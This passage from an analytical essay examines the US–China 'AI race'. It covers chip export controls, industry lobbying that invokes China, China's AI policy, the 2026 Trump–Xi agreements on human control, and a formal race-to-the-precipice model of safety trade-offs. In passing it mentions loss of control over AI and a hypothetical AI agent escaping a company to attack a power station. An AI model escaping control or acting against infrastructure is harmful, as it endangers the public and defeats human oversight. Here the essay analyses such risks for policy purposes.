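At the same time, the government formally repealed Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which it had never enforced. The rule would have required licences to export advanced chips worldwide and to export the weights of the most advanced models. The United States has therefore tightened its control of chips while dropping a control on the export of model weights.

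Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that officials will review the data-centre licences case by case, as they do the H200 licences. They can approve most applications one year and refuse most the next without changing the rules, so the same regulations could serve both people who want to sell to China and people who want to cut it off.

### China as an argument against regulation

Companies were citing competition with China to argue against domestic regulation well before ChatGPT. In April 2018 senators questioned Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. He accepted that companies should get special consent for sensitive features such as facial recognition, but said that Americans must be able to innovate in them, or "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Chinese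 police were buying facial recognition at the time to deal with protests, but Zuckerberg treated China's progress in it as a commercial problem.

Some speakers have gone further and described regulation itself as Chinese. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024, identifies a common theme of "AI nationalism", the belief that American AI companies promote the country's culture, values and interests through their work. Rijul Gupta, the head of DeepMedia AI, warned senators against "adopting regulations that China has put in place". China's rules contain a great deal of censorship, but they also require security assessments, which a democracy could adopt without the censorship.

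Opponents of a California bill, SB 1047, also used the argument in 2024. The bill would have made companies test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website which warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. His stated objection was that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security, so the veto doesn't show that the China argument persuaded him.

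OpenAI made the China argument more systematically in March 2025, when the White House asked for advice on its coming AI Action Plan. Transformer counts more than 30 mentions of China in the company's submission, which invoked China in support of every policy it proposed. OpenAI wanted faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI, and looser copyright restrictions on training data. A Chinese company that doesn't pay for books may well have a cost advantage over an American one that does, but that has little to do with whether AI helps the Communist Party stay in power.

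The White House published the plan in July as *Winning the Race* and wrote in its first sentence that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn't Real* describes the plan's calls to remove barriers to innovation and cut red tape. The plan also promoted exports of American AI to allies and discouraged regulation by individual states. But it also called for research into how AI systems work and for government tests of the security risks of frontier models.

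Vice President JD Vance had combined the two halves of the argument in Paris that February, warning that authoritarian regimes had used AI to strengthen their surveillance and that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The first warning does not support the second unless lighter rules in America would reduce surveillance in China, and he did not explain how they would.

The argument does not always succeed. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. One lobbyist argued that state-by-state rules would slow the country down in its race with China, and advertisements in a well-funded campaign said that "we can't let China get the upper hand". The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban.

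In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future, a campaign group that raised more than $100 million and opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". In 2026, Capelouto writes, a group backed by technology figures paid influencers to present China as a technological threat. Others blamed Chinese propaganda for local opposition to data centres, a claim experts called far-fetched. Hindustan Times' *When AI companies sell models and fear, read between the lines* reports that 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter that July urging governments not to "drive innovation overseas".

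### The companies' part in spreading the argument

The most direct study of this lobbying is *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues. One of the four wrote the Transformer article, which is largely based on the study. The article follows the argument from 2017 onwards through testimony, company submissions, advertisements and essays, and traces the government contracts, political donations and previous jobs of the people making it.

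The authors found that technology companies used the race to promote export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Their examples show a close match between what people asked for and what their companies sold:

| Speaker or group | What they wanted, citing China | Their financial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Karp, Palantir | American dominance in AI and a bigger Pentagon AI budget | Palantir won military contracts worth up to $10 billion |
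| Alexandr Wang, then at Scale AI | Faster adoption of AI by the armed forces | Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022 |
| Nvidia | Freedom to sell chips abroad | It makes the chips |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Tighter controls on chips for China | Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies |
| American Edge Project | No patchwork of state AI laws | Meta funds it |

Nvidia and Anthropic both say they want America to win, but they disagree about chip policy, and each recommends the policy that would help its own business. The industry therefore did not have a single plan.

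The article illustrates the pattern with examples but doesn't count how often companies mentioned China compared with jobs, cost or free speech. It also doesn't compare politicians who heard the argument with similar politicians who didn't. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but AI also improved greatly in those years, so the Pentagon might have asked for more without any lobbying. The best evidence of influence on a single decision is Huang's success over the H20.

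It is also unclear how much of the argument began with companies. Rendall and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh as writing that "US-associated actors" almost entirely constructed the story of a race to superintelligence. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* mainly blames actors with industry motives, who have used the race to resist regulation since the mid-2010s. A review by He and Heeks of academic and policy writing on an "AI cold war" found that state officials and policy pundits largely drove the framing, because they saw AI as vital to national security and ideological competition. The NSCAI fits both accounts, since Congress created it and a former Google chief executive led it. Politicians also needed little persuading. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) recalls that Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, told colleagues within days of R1's release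 that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment".

Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation that focuses on global catastrophic risks and also supports the centre where the article's author works. Another of the paper's four authors, Shakeel Hashim, edits Transformer. Such a funder might welcome an attack on an argument against safety rules. But the article also names the foundation among the groups that seem to have shaped Biden's chip policy, and reports its $30 million grant to OpenAI and its close links with Anthropic. The funding link is a reason to check the article's evidence, most of which consists of public statements.

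### Whether deregulation would help America win

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, asks whether giving up safety rules would bring the security that supporters of deregulation promise. He leaves aside whether there is really a race. He thinks deregulation would bring that security only if three things were true: safety rules slow companies down substantially, a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, and that lead brings more security than the rules would have provided.

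On the first point, he cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If leads vanish that quickly, a country that gives up its safety rules to get ahead soon loses the advantage. This objection is strong against the mild version of step 4 but weaker against the strong version, in which a lead of a few months could be decisive.

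Abiri's second point has less evidence behind it. He argues that clear rules can help innovation by reducing uncertainty, but he acknowledges in a footnote that much of the research concerns environmental regulation. Carmakers usually had years to prepare for emissions standards, while an AI company may release several models in one year. A required month-long safety test would therefore disrupt a carmaker less than an AI company. Rules differ in how much they slow companies, so the evidence doesn't support a general claim that regulation helps or hurts innovation.

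On the third point, Abiri sorts dangers by how soon they could arrive, using a framework from Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony. He expects cyberattacks and mass disinformation in the near term, then easier access to biological weapons, and later AI that people cannot control. Defeating a rival would not remove these dangers, since a terrorist can use an American model as well as a Chinese one. He goes too far when he writes that deregulation "guarantees" the release of uncontrollable AI, because companies may take precautions that the law doesn't require. But a government that drops safety rules to gain a lead needs to show that the lead is worth the added risk, and the Action Plan's slogan doesn't do that.

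### Race in the racial sense

In *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024), Kerry McInerney draws on Asian American studies to argue that talk of an AI arms race is racialised in two ways. It presents China and the West as opposed civilisations, which makes cooperation seem impossible. It also revives the "Yellow Peril", an old European and American fear that Asians, and especially Chinese people, would overrun or control the West.

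Samuel Huntington, who also described the king's dilemma, made the phrase "clash of civilisations" famous. Officials have sometimes made the racial element explicit. In 2019 Kiron Skinner, then head of policy planning at the State Department, said that China was America's first great-power competitor that was "not Caucasian", although the United States had fought Japan in the Second World War.

McInerney interprets rhetoric and doesn't measure how often people use it or how it changes policy. Critics of the Communist Party can avoid treating Chinese people in general as the rival by naming the party, its police or a particular company. This matters for the argument about entrenchment because techno-authoritarianism has harmed Chinese citizens most, and treating them as the rival overlooks that harm.

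### Motives and the threat

The lobbying record shows that companies invoke the race with China when it suits them, but it is weaker evidence that they don't believe in it. Someone who thinks AI will decide the balance of power has a good reason to found an AI company or sell AI to the army, so sincere believers would also hold opinions that match their interests in much the same way. A few cases do suggest that companies use the race as a sales technique. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

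Someone can accept everything that critics say about the lobbying and still think that steps 1 and 2 are true. The evidence on Chinese policing comes from procurement records, leaked documents and people the police detained, and none of it depends on whether Altman or Huang believes what he says about China. In a 2021 essay, Whittaker, Ahmed and Kak of the AI Now Institute criticised the use of China as an argument for shielding American companies from regulation, but they also called for holding both Chinese and American actors accountable for violating people's rights.

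Several people who want to stay ahead of China also want safety rules. Altman asked senators in May 2023 for an agency that would license the most powerful models. In August 2024 Anthropic told Newsom that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs. *U.S. "AI Doomsday"* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that on 12 September 2026 Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. This fits his earlier view that a large lead over China would give democracies time to be careful.

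The Trump administration has also moved away from the policy it first based on the race. In June 2026 Trump ordered a "voluntary framework" for the government to examine leading models for up to 30 days before their release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which Washington had developed against China, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The order says it creates no licensing requirement, but an October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concludes that in practice it amounts to one.

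Step 6 is that democracies should loosen their own rules and restrict their rivals. In the first half of 2026 the American government approved hundreds of thousands of advanced chips for Chinese companies and then forced an American company to withdraw its best models, while still saying it meant to win the race. There may have been good reasons for both decisions, but the public can't properly judge the forced withdrawal. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about how the framework works, according to The Information.

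## Does China's AI policy aim at the same finish line?

The American government says it means to win a race, but it can win only if China is trying to reach the same finish line. The clearest public statements of what the Chinese government wants from AI are the AI+ Initiative of August 2025 and the 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature adopted in March 2026. Neither sets AGI as a target, but both include plans for policing and national security that do not depend on AGI.

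### The AI+ Initiative

The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) tells ministries and provinces to use AI in six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. The Council wants new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The document's examples include farm drones, virtual teachers, and AI for elder care and dangerous jobs.

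These are targets for AI use, and they are fairly loose because the Council did not explain what counts towards the 70%. If a phone with a built-in assistant counts, officials could report success without much change in how anybody works.

The section on governance is more relevant to the entrenchment argument. The Council asks for more AI in managing public security and in "public security early warning", and for AI that identifies information online more precisely. A programme to spread ordinary AI through the whole government will therefore also spread it through the police. The Communist Party's political goals include staying in power, and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the party has long asked what a technology can do for its "economic, political and social goals" within about five years.

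### AGI in the Five-Year Plan

The AI+ Initiative does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. The Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030, mentions AGI only briefly. The plan encourages work on several kinds of AI and then adds that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on an internet forum, points out that this takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document.

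Analysts disagree about how much to read into the phrase. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, describes the wording as deliberately cautious, because "exploring" a path involves no date or commitment to one method. The Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", a much less dramatic goal. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert comments, the writer Johanna Costigan notes that the government's 2026 work report doesn't mention AGI and infers that Beijing sees it as a longer-term project. The plan also lists a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" among its brain-science projects, so officials are funding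 more than one approach, though being one of many listed research projects does not make it a crash programme.

AI as a whole is far more prominent in the new plan than in the 2021 one. The economist Martin Chorzempa, writing for DigiChina, counts 52 mentions, up from six. Concordia AI counts 30, which is still a large increase. Chorzempa also finds language much like Washington's. Chinese planners write about winning the "strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition", while the American AI Action Plan aims for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Both governments want to speed up AI development and use. They differ most over the role of the state, with the Americans mainly wanting to remove rules while the Chinese want to direct money and government purchases.

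MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that China has promised "extraordinary measures" to become a global leader in AI and other advanced fields. The plan itself applies that phrase to what it calls key core technologies, and its examples are chips, machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing, not AI models. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, also connects the phrase mainly to chips, and describes China's effort to make its own as "Manhattan Project-like". China does have a crash programme, but its aim is to end the country's reliance on foreign chip suppliers.

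### Whether the race is a Western story

Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI to improve manufacturing, health care, research, education and government services, not to achieve AGI. He called the Chinese "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled" that June in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026). GMF's *China's Next Technology Push* interprets the Five-Year Plan in the same way. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which countries competed over without any of them winning.

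Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who led the study of AI lobbying in Washington, went further in an earlier paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He argued that the strong form of the race, in which countries compete for a decisive strategic advantage, is largely an American fiction. He called this fiction dangerous partly because it distorts reality and partly because it could come true if each side starts to race because it believes the other already has.

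There is good evidence for his view besides the wording of the plans. Transformer reports that the Chinese government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would need to do. The Five-Year Plan does include a national computing network, but Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China explains in the DigiChina collection that the network is meant to send work to data centres with spare capacity. This would help thousands of ordinary users but would help little in training one enormous model, which requires many chips close together.

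China's chip policy is stronger evidence of its aims than its published plans, because officials could leave an ambition out of a plan but would have little reason to hold back the companies that were supposed to achieve it. In 2025 China's internet regulator banned purchases of Nvidia's chips, and in November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s while China tried to build its own supply. A government that believed AGI was near, and that whoever built it first would dominate the world, would be unlikely to turn away the best chips it could get.

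The case for the Western-story thesis also has weaknesses, including that it often compares Chinese government documents with the statements of American companies. In the United States, too, it is mainly companies that pursue AGI, while the Trump administration's 2025 plan concentrated on adoption and exports. Some Chinese companies share the goal of AGI. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, has said publicly that he wants to create it, and so have the heads of Zhipu and Alibaba. Chan replies that this isn't the overriding goal for most Chinese developers. Some leading Chinese scientists also doubt that ever larger language models will lead to AGI, and think it will need a body that can act in the physical world.

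It is also hard to separate what Chinese companies want from what their resources allow. Chan attributes their focus on cheap, efficient models partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to a shortage of chips and capital. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Transformer that it would make no sense for Chinese developers to bet everything on computing power, because they have less of it. If Chinese factories could make chips as good as Nvidia's, they might well choose differently. Today's policy is therefore only moderate evidence of what China will aim for in, say, 2030.

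Western writers didn't invent the rivalry itself. China's State Council set its goal of world leadership in AI in 2017, five years before the first American controls on AI chips. R. David Edelman, who worked on technology policy in the Obama White House, said on the Brookings podcast that American officials often use the race to justify policies after the fact, whereas in China it is "more baked into the dynamic". In April 2026, China also blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company founded in China that had moved to Singapore. Zhang (2026), a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, interprets this as a warning that China will not let its most promising AI firms leave.

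Ó hÉigeartaigh is therefore right about the strong form of the race, as far as public evidence shows. Chinese officials want to lead the world in AI, but in their plans they do not mention any single breakthrough that would permanently decide the race. American policy has probably made them more competitive. Paul Triolo, another DigiChina contributor, finds the new plan more driven by security than its predecessor, which the government drafted before the main chip controls.

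### Money and models

American companies are spending far more on AI than Chinese companies. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. In April Chan put the combined plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion for 2026 alone, and by October Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) put them at as much as $740 billion. On average, each of the four is spending about ten times as much as Alibaba. American companies control roughly 70% of the world's computing power for AI and Chinese companies about 10%, according to former Pentagon official Colin Kahl's Foreign Affairs essay *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026).

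This comparison leaves out much of what the Chinese state contributes. China has a new $138 billion national venture capital fund, with robots and other physical uses of AI among its main targets. By the end of 2025, Chinese banks had lent 3.63 trillion yuan, roughly $500 billion, to small and medium technology firms of all kinds. Some data centres that use Chinese AI chips reportedly get subsidies that halve their electricity costs. But this support is spread over many industries, while the American companies are putting most of their money into data centres.

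Chinese models are closer to American ones than the spending suggests. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap was larger in cybersecurity, where the research group Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models trailed by six to seven months.

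President Trump has claimed a much bigger lead of "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", but did not explain how he measured it. Raschka's estimate uses test scores and covers only models that the public can use, so it misses the stronger models that American companies keep to themselves. It also does not directly measure Chinese closed models. The true gap between the two countries could be larger or smaller than three months, but a claim of 18 months would need strong evidence.

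Even with a gap of three months, Chinese companies could stay close behind for years without taking the lead, to the extent that they learn from American models. Some of their progress has come from distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all reported large distillation campaigns. Chan thinks distillation explains only part of China's progress, and points to original Chinese research that American scientists respect.

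The small gap weakens the case that a lead in AI would become military domination. Even if progress sped up tenfold, as Aschenbrenner's figures imply, a three-month lead would equal only two and a half years of ordinary progress, far less than the coalition's lead in his Gulf War comparison.

### Four different races

People use "the AI race" for at least four contests, and the answer to who is ahead depends on which one they mean.

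| Contest | Who leads | Can anyone win it? |
|---|---|---|
| Building AGI | The United States, in models and computing power | Only if the first to build it can stop the others from following |
| Military use | Probably the United States | In a particular war, but rivals can catch up afterwards |
| Use in the economy | Neither overall | No, because both countries can gain |
| World market share | The United States in revenue, China in downloads of open-weight models | One side can lead, but customers can switch |

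**AGI.** Kahl rejects the idea of a single finish line and expects the United States and China each to lead in some areas. Späth (2026), a researcher at the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, disagrees in *The Great AI Game*. He thinks most countries can get all the AI they need without building the best models, but that for the United States and China the contest really is "first-past-the-post". He also describes a "rubber-band dynamic" in which open models catch up with the best ones within months. These two claims are hard to reconcile, because being first is worth little if a rival arrives a few months later. Späth's view would be more convincing if American companies could stop others from copying their models, which he says they are trying to do.

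A winner would also need to know the race was over. Edelman doubts there will be an obvious moment when someone reaches AGI, and says one could argue that a form of it already exists.

**Military use.** The United States has far more recent combat experience than China. Späth reports that the Pentagon's Maven system helped planners choose more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours in February 2026, and that in tests a team of 20 using it worked as fast as 2,000 people had in the 2003 Iraq war. These figures measure speed, not whether the planners chose the right targets. China's armed forces have fought no major war since 1979, so their abilities are harder to judge, but their ambitions are clear. Janes, the defence publisher, reports that China's Five-Year Plan prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, with AI and unmanned and autonomous systems. In military AI, at least, the two countries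 seem to want much the same thing.

**Use in the economy.** China is ahead in some physical uses of AI. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, writes in the DigiChina collection that driverless taxis operate in more than 20 Chinese cities and only six American ones. The Chinese company Unitree made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. But Chan thinks American companies still have the best self-driving technology. Many Chinese organisations are also poorly prepared to use AI. Schaefer cites a cloud utilisation rate of about 28% in China, compared with 60% in the United States. Arcesati warns in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that Beijing's enthusiasm does not guarantee success. In any case, American hospitals lose nothing when Chinese hospitals start to use AI.

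**World market share.** American companies earn much more from their models, which most customers have to rent. Chinese companies give many of theirs away, and these have overtaken American models in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Edelman says some American companies are uneasy about Chinese models but use them anyway because they can cost 5% as much. China's lead in downloads is less secure than a lead in chips or telephone networks, because a download earns nothing and a developer can replace one open model with another.

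The mild version of step 4 depends on market share and economic use, and the strong version depends on AGI. The United States could build AGI first and still lose most of the world's customers to cheaper Chinese models. A ruler doesn't have to win a race to entrench himself at home, so whether AI helps the Communist Party control China doesn't depend on who wins any of the four contests.

### Official talks in 2026

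Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, and each meeting produced some promise about AI. During the Beijing summit in May, Bessent announced that "the two AI superpowers" would start talking and agree on a protocol of best practices to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups. He said the talks were possible only because the United States was in the lead (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). This is a version of step 5 with an unusual conclusion, since Bessent used the American lead as a reason to negotiate.

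At the September summit in Washington, the two governments set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). "Super intelligence" here means AI, a name Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. China's foreign ministry confirmed the channel. But Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up American technology to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

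HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in command of them. An incident channel could be useful even between governments that distrust each other. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked a Chinese power station, for example, Washington could quickly tell Beijing that it had not ordered the attack.

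Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced new limits on China's remote access to chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the limits, but the meeting went ahead. Xi called for closer communication on AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

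Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had also agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he added that this would not affect the competition for AI supremacy. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the meeting mentions the agreement. Xi and President Biden had made a narrower promise in 2024, to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and their governments put it in writing. The new promise covers much more. But nobody has defined a "major" operation or how much involvement is enough, so an officer who approves a machine's list of targets in a few seconds arguably counts as involved.

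Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would also establish "joint guardrails" for the technology, which he worried "may be too super". He had previously argued that rules would help China win. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. The next session of the dialogue was due by the end of November. The Korea Times took this to mean the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen, and neither government seems to have published an account of a separate session. Trump and Xi expect to meet again this month at the G20 summit in Florida.

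## The proposal for an American Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024, an official commission in Washington advised Congress to race China to AGI, two years before Trump and Xi discussed guardrails in Shenzhen. Congress doesn't seem to have acted on the advice, but the recommendation is the clearest case of an official body adopting the strong version of step 4, which holds that the first country to build the technology could dominate the rest. Several researchers have since argued that such a race would endanger the country that started it.

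### What the Commission proposed

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to advise it on China. In *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of its annual report, the Commission asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

The proposal includes two practical steps. Congress would give the executive branch money and the authority to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in a system that lets the government put its orders ahead of those from a supplier's other customers. The proposal has no budget, deadline or lead agency, and it does not address safety or what the government should do with AGI after acquiring it.

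The proposal's goal is also unclear. The Commission defined AGI as AI that is at least as good as people across all cognitive domains, which is roughly the usual meaning, but added that it would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence. A government could build AGI in the usual sense and still have no decisive advantage over a rival with slightly weaker AI.

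American AI probably already has enough money. The original Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $30 billion in today's money, a small fraction of what the largest American technology companies already plan to spend this year. A government programme would mainly add secrecy, central control and an official American aim of building AGI first, which other governments would notice at once.

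The Commission held six public hearings that year and heard 59 expert witnesses, according to its *2024 Executive Summary*, but its key findings describe no Chinese programme to build AGI. The Commission judged that the United States was ahead in AI models and computing power, that the United States and its allies were ahead in advanced chips, and that China was having "mixed success" in AI. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024), called the evidence for a race to superintelligence "threadbare". That seems fair about AGI, but not about AI in general, where China's ambitions are well documented.

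A defender could reply that China would hide such a programme. The Commission openly used this reasoning a year later about quantum computers that could break codes. In its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025), it wrote that it "presumes" China is racing to build them and is probably concealing its most advanced work. A military planner may be wise to presume the worst, but a lack of evidence could never prove the presumption wrong.

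The original Manhattan Project is an awkward precedent. The scientists who pressed for it feared a German bomb, but by 1942 Germany had given up on building one in time for the war, and American investigators did not confirm this until late 1944. As Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap*, the project also leaked key information to the Soviet Union. The Soviets tested a bomb in 1949, ending a four-year American monopoly that had never given the United States control over Moscow.

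### What became of the proposal

The AGI project was one of 32 recommendations in the 2024 report. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg described the Commission as generally hardline and noted that the government often does not act on its advice. In February 2025 two commissioners, Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, discussed the proposal with Axios (2025), which saw broad support in both parties for outcompeting China. But in December 2024 Katzke and Futerman found that the idea of a race to superintelligence had not yet had much influence on military or industrial policy. Most American politicians wanted a general technological lead, which a country can pursue without a crash programme for AGI.

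By the following November the Commission had other priorities. It asked for a "Quantum First" goal by 2030, a stronger biotechnology industry, and a rule that Chinese customers could rent the most advanced chips over the internet but not buy them. Its public recommendations did not include the AGI project, although one recommendation on technology competition is in a classified annex. *Two Loops*, a research paper the Commission published in March 2026, keeps the 2024 definition of AGI but is mostly about factories. It argues that China can gather valuable industrial data by deploying open models, so it might gain an advantage even if controls on computing power succeed. This argument is much closer to the mild version of step 4.

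The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 with an order that invokes the Manhattan Project, is the closest thing to the original proposal. It gives national laboratories AI tools and data for scientific research, but it is not a programme to build AGI.

### A model of a race

The argument about how a race affects safety predates the proposal. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works safely.

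A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anybody is, including itself. All *n* teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*µ*. Beating a rival is worth *s × e* to it, so it gains ε*se*/*µ*. But it might have won anyway, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

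*s = µ / (e × n)*, or complete safety if *µ* is at least *e × n*

Safety falls as enmity rises, because each team has more to gain from beating the others. It also falls as the number of teams rises, because a team with many rivals will probably lose and so has less reason to worry about how dangerous its own AI would be. Everyone is safer when talent and resources matter more (a higher *µ*), because a team then gains less by skimping on precautions.

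The formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everybody knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Knowing more about the other teams makes disaster more likely in all four cases, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A leading team that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Inspections that showed each of two countries exactly how far the other had got could therefore do harm unless they also stopped the race. Extra teams usually increase the danger, but they can reduce it if each team knows only its own capability and *µ* is high. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

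The model is more useful for showing which changes make a race more dangerous than for its percentages, which are not forecasts because nobody knows the real value of *µ*. Its teams can't sign treaties, steal each other's work or attack each other. It also assumes that safety always slows a team down, though in practice a company might sell more of an AI that customers can rely on.

### How enmity changes the acceptable risk

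The same values can show how much danger a government might accept in order to win. The risks in this illustration are invented. Suppose a country can win with an AI that has a disaster risk of *p*, or lose to a rival whose AI has a disaster risk of *q*. Winning is worth 1 − *p*, and losing is worth (1 − *e*)(1 − *q*). The country prefers to win if

1 − *p* > (1 − *e*)(1 − *q*)

If the rival's risk is 20%, the results are:

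| Enmity | Value of losing | Highest disaster risk worth accepting to win |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 92% |

In this calculation, *e* represents the fear of authoritarian entrenchment. Two officials could agree about every technical risk and still disagree about whether to build a dangerous AI, because one thinks a Chinese victory would reduce the future's value by a tenth and the other thinks by half. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials in an AI race might come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control, much as some people in the Cold War said "Better dead than Red".

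An official should therefore count in *e* only the harm that a Chinese victory would add compared with an American one. Much of the harm to people in China could happen whoever wins, unless the winner used its lead to prevent it. Aschenbrenner's plan promises Beijing non-interference, so under that plan *e* should include almost none of the repression inside China and consist mainly of the danger that China would impose its rule on other countries.

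The comparison also overstates the case for racing, because no country can simply choose to win. Suppose that if both countries are careful, the United States has a 50% chance of being first, and either country's AI has a 10% risk of disaster. An American sprint raises the chance of being first to 70%, but both countries take less care and the risk rises to 30%. If a rival's victory is half as bad as extinction (*e* = 0.5), the careful path is worth 0.675 and the sprint 0.595. The sprint is better only if *e* is above about 0.83. On these numbers, an official who thinks a rival's victory would be bad, but not nearly as bad as extinction, should reject the sprint.

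### Being overtaken, starting a war and losing control

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to AGI would expose the United States to three dangers. The first is that China could win. This is a weak objection by itself, since a country can also lose by not competing. It is stronger if, as they believe, China is not yet racing to superintelligence. An American crash programme might persuade Beijing to start its own, and the United States would then face a much more determined rival.

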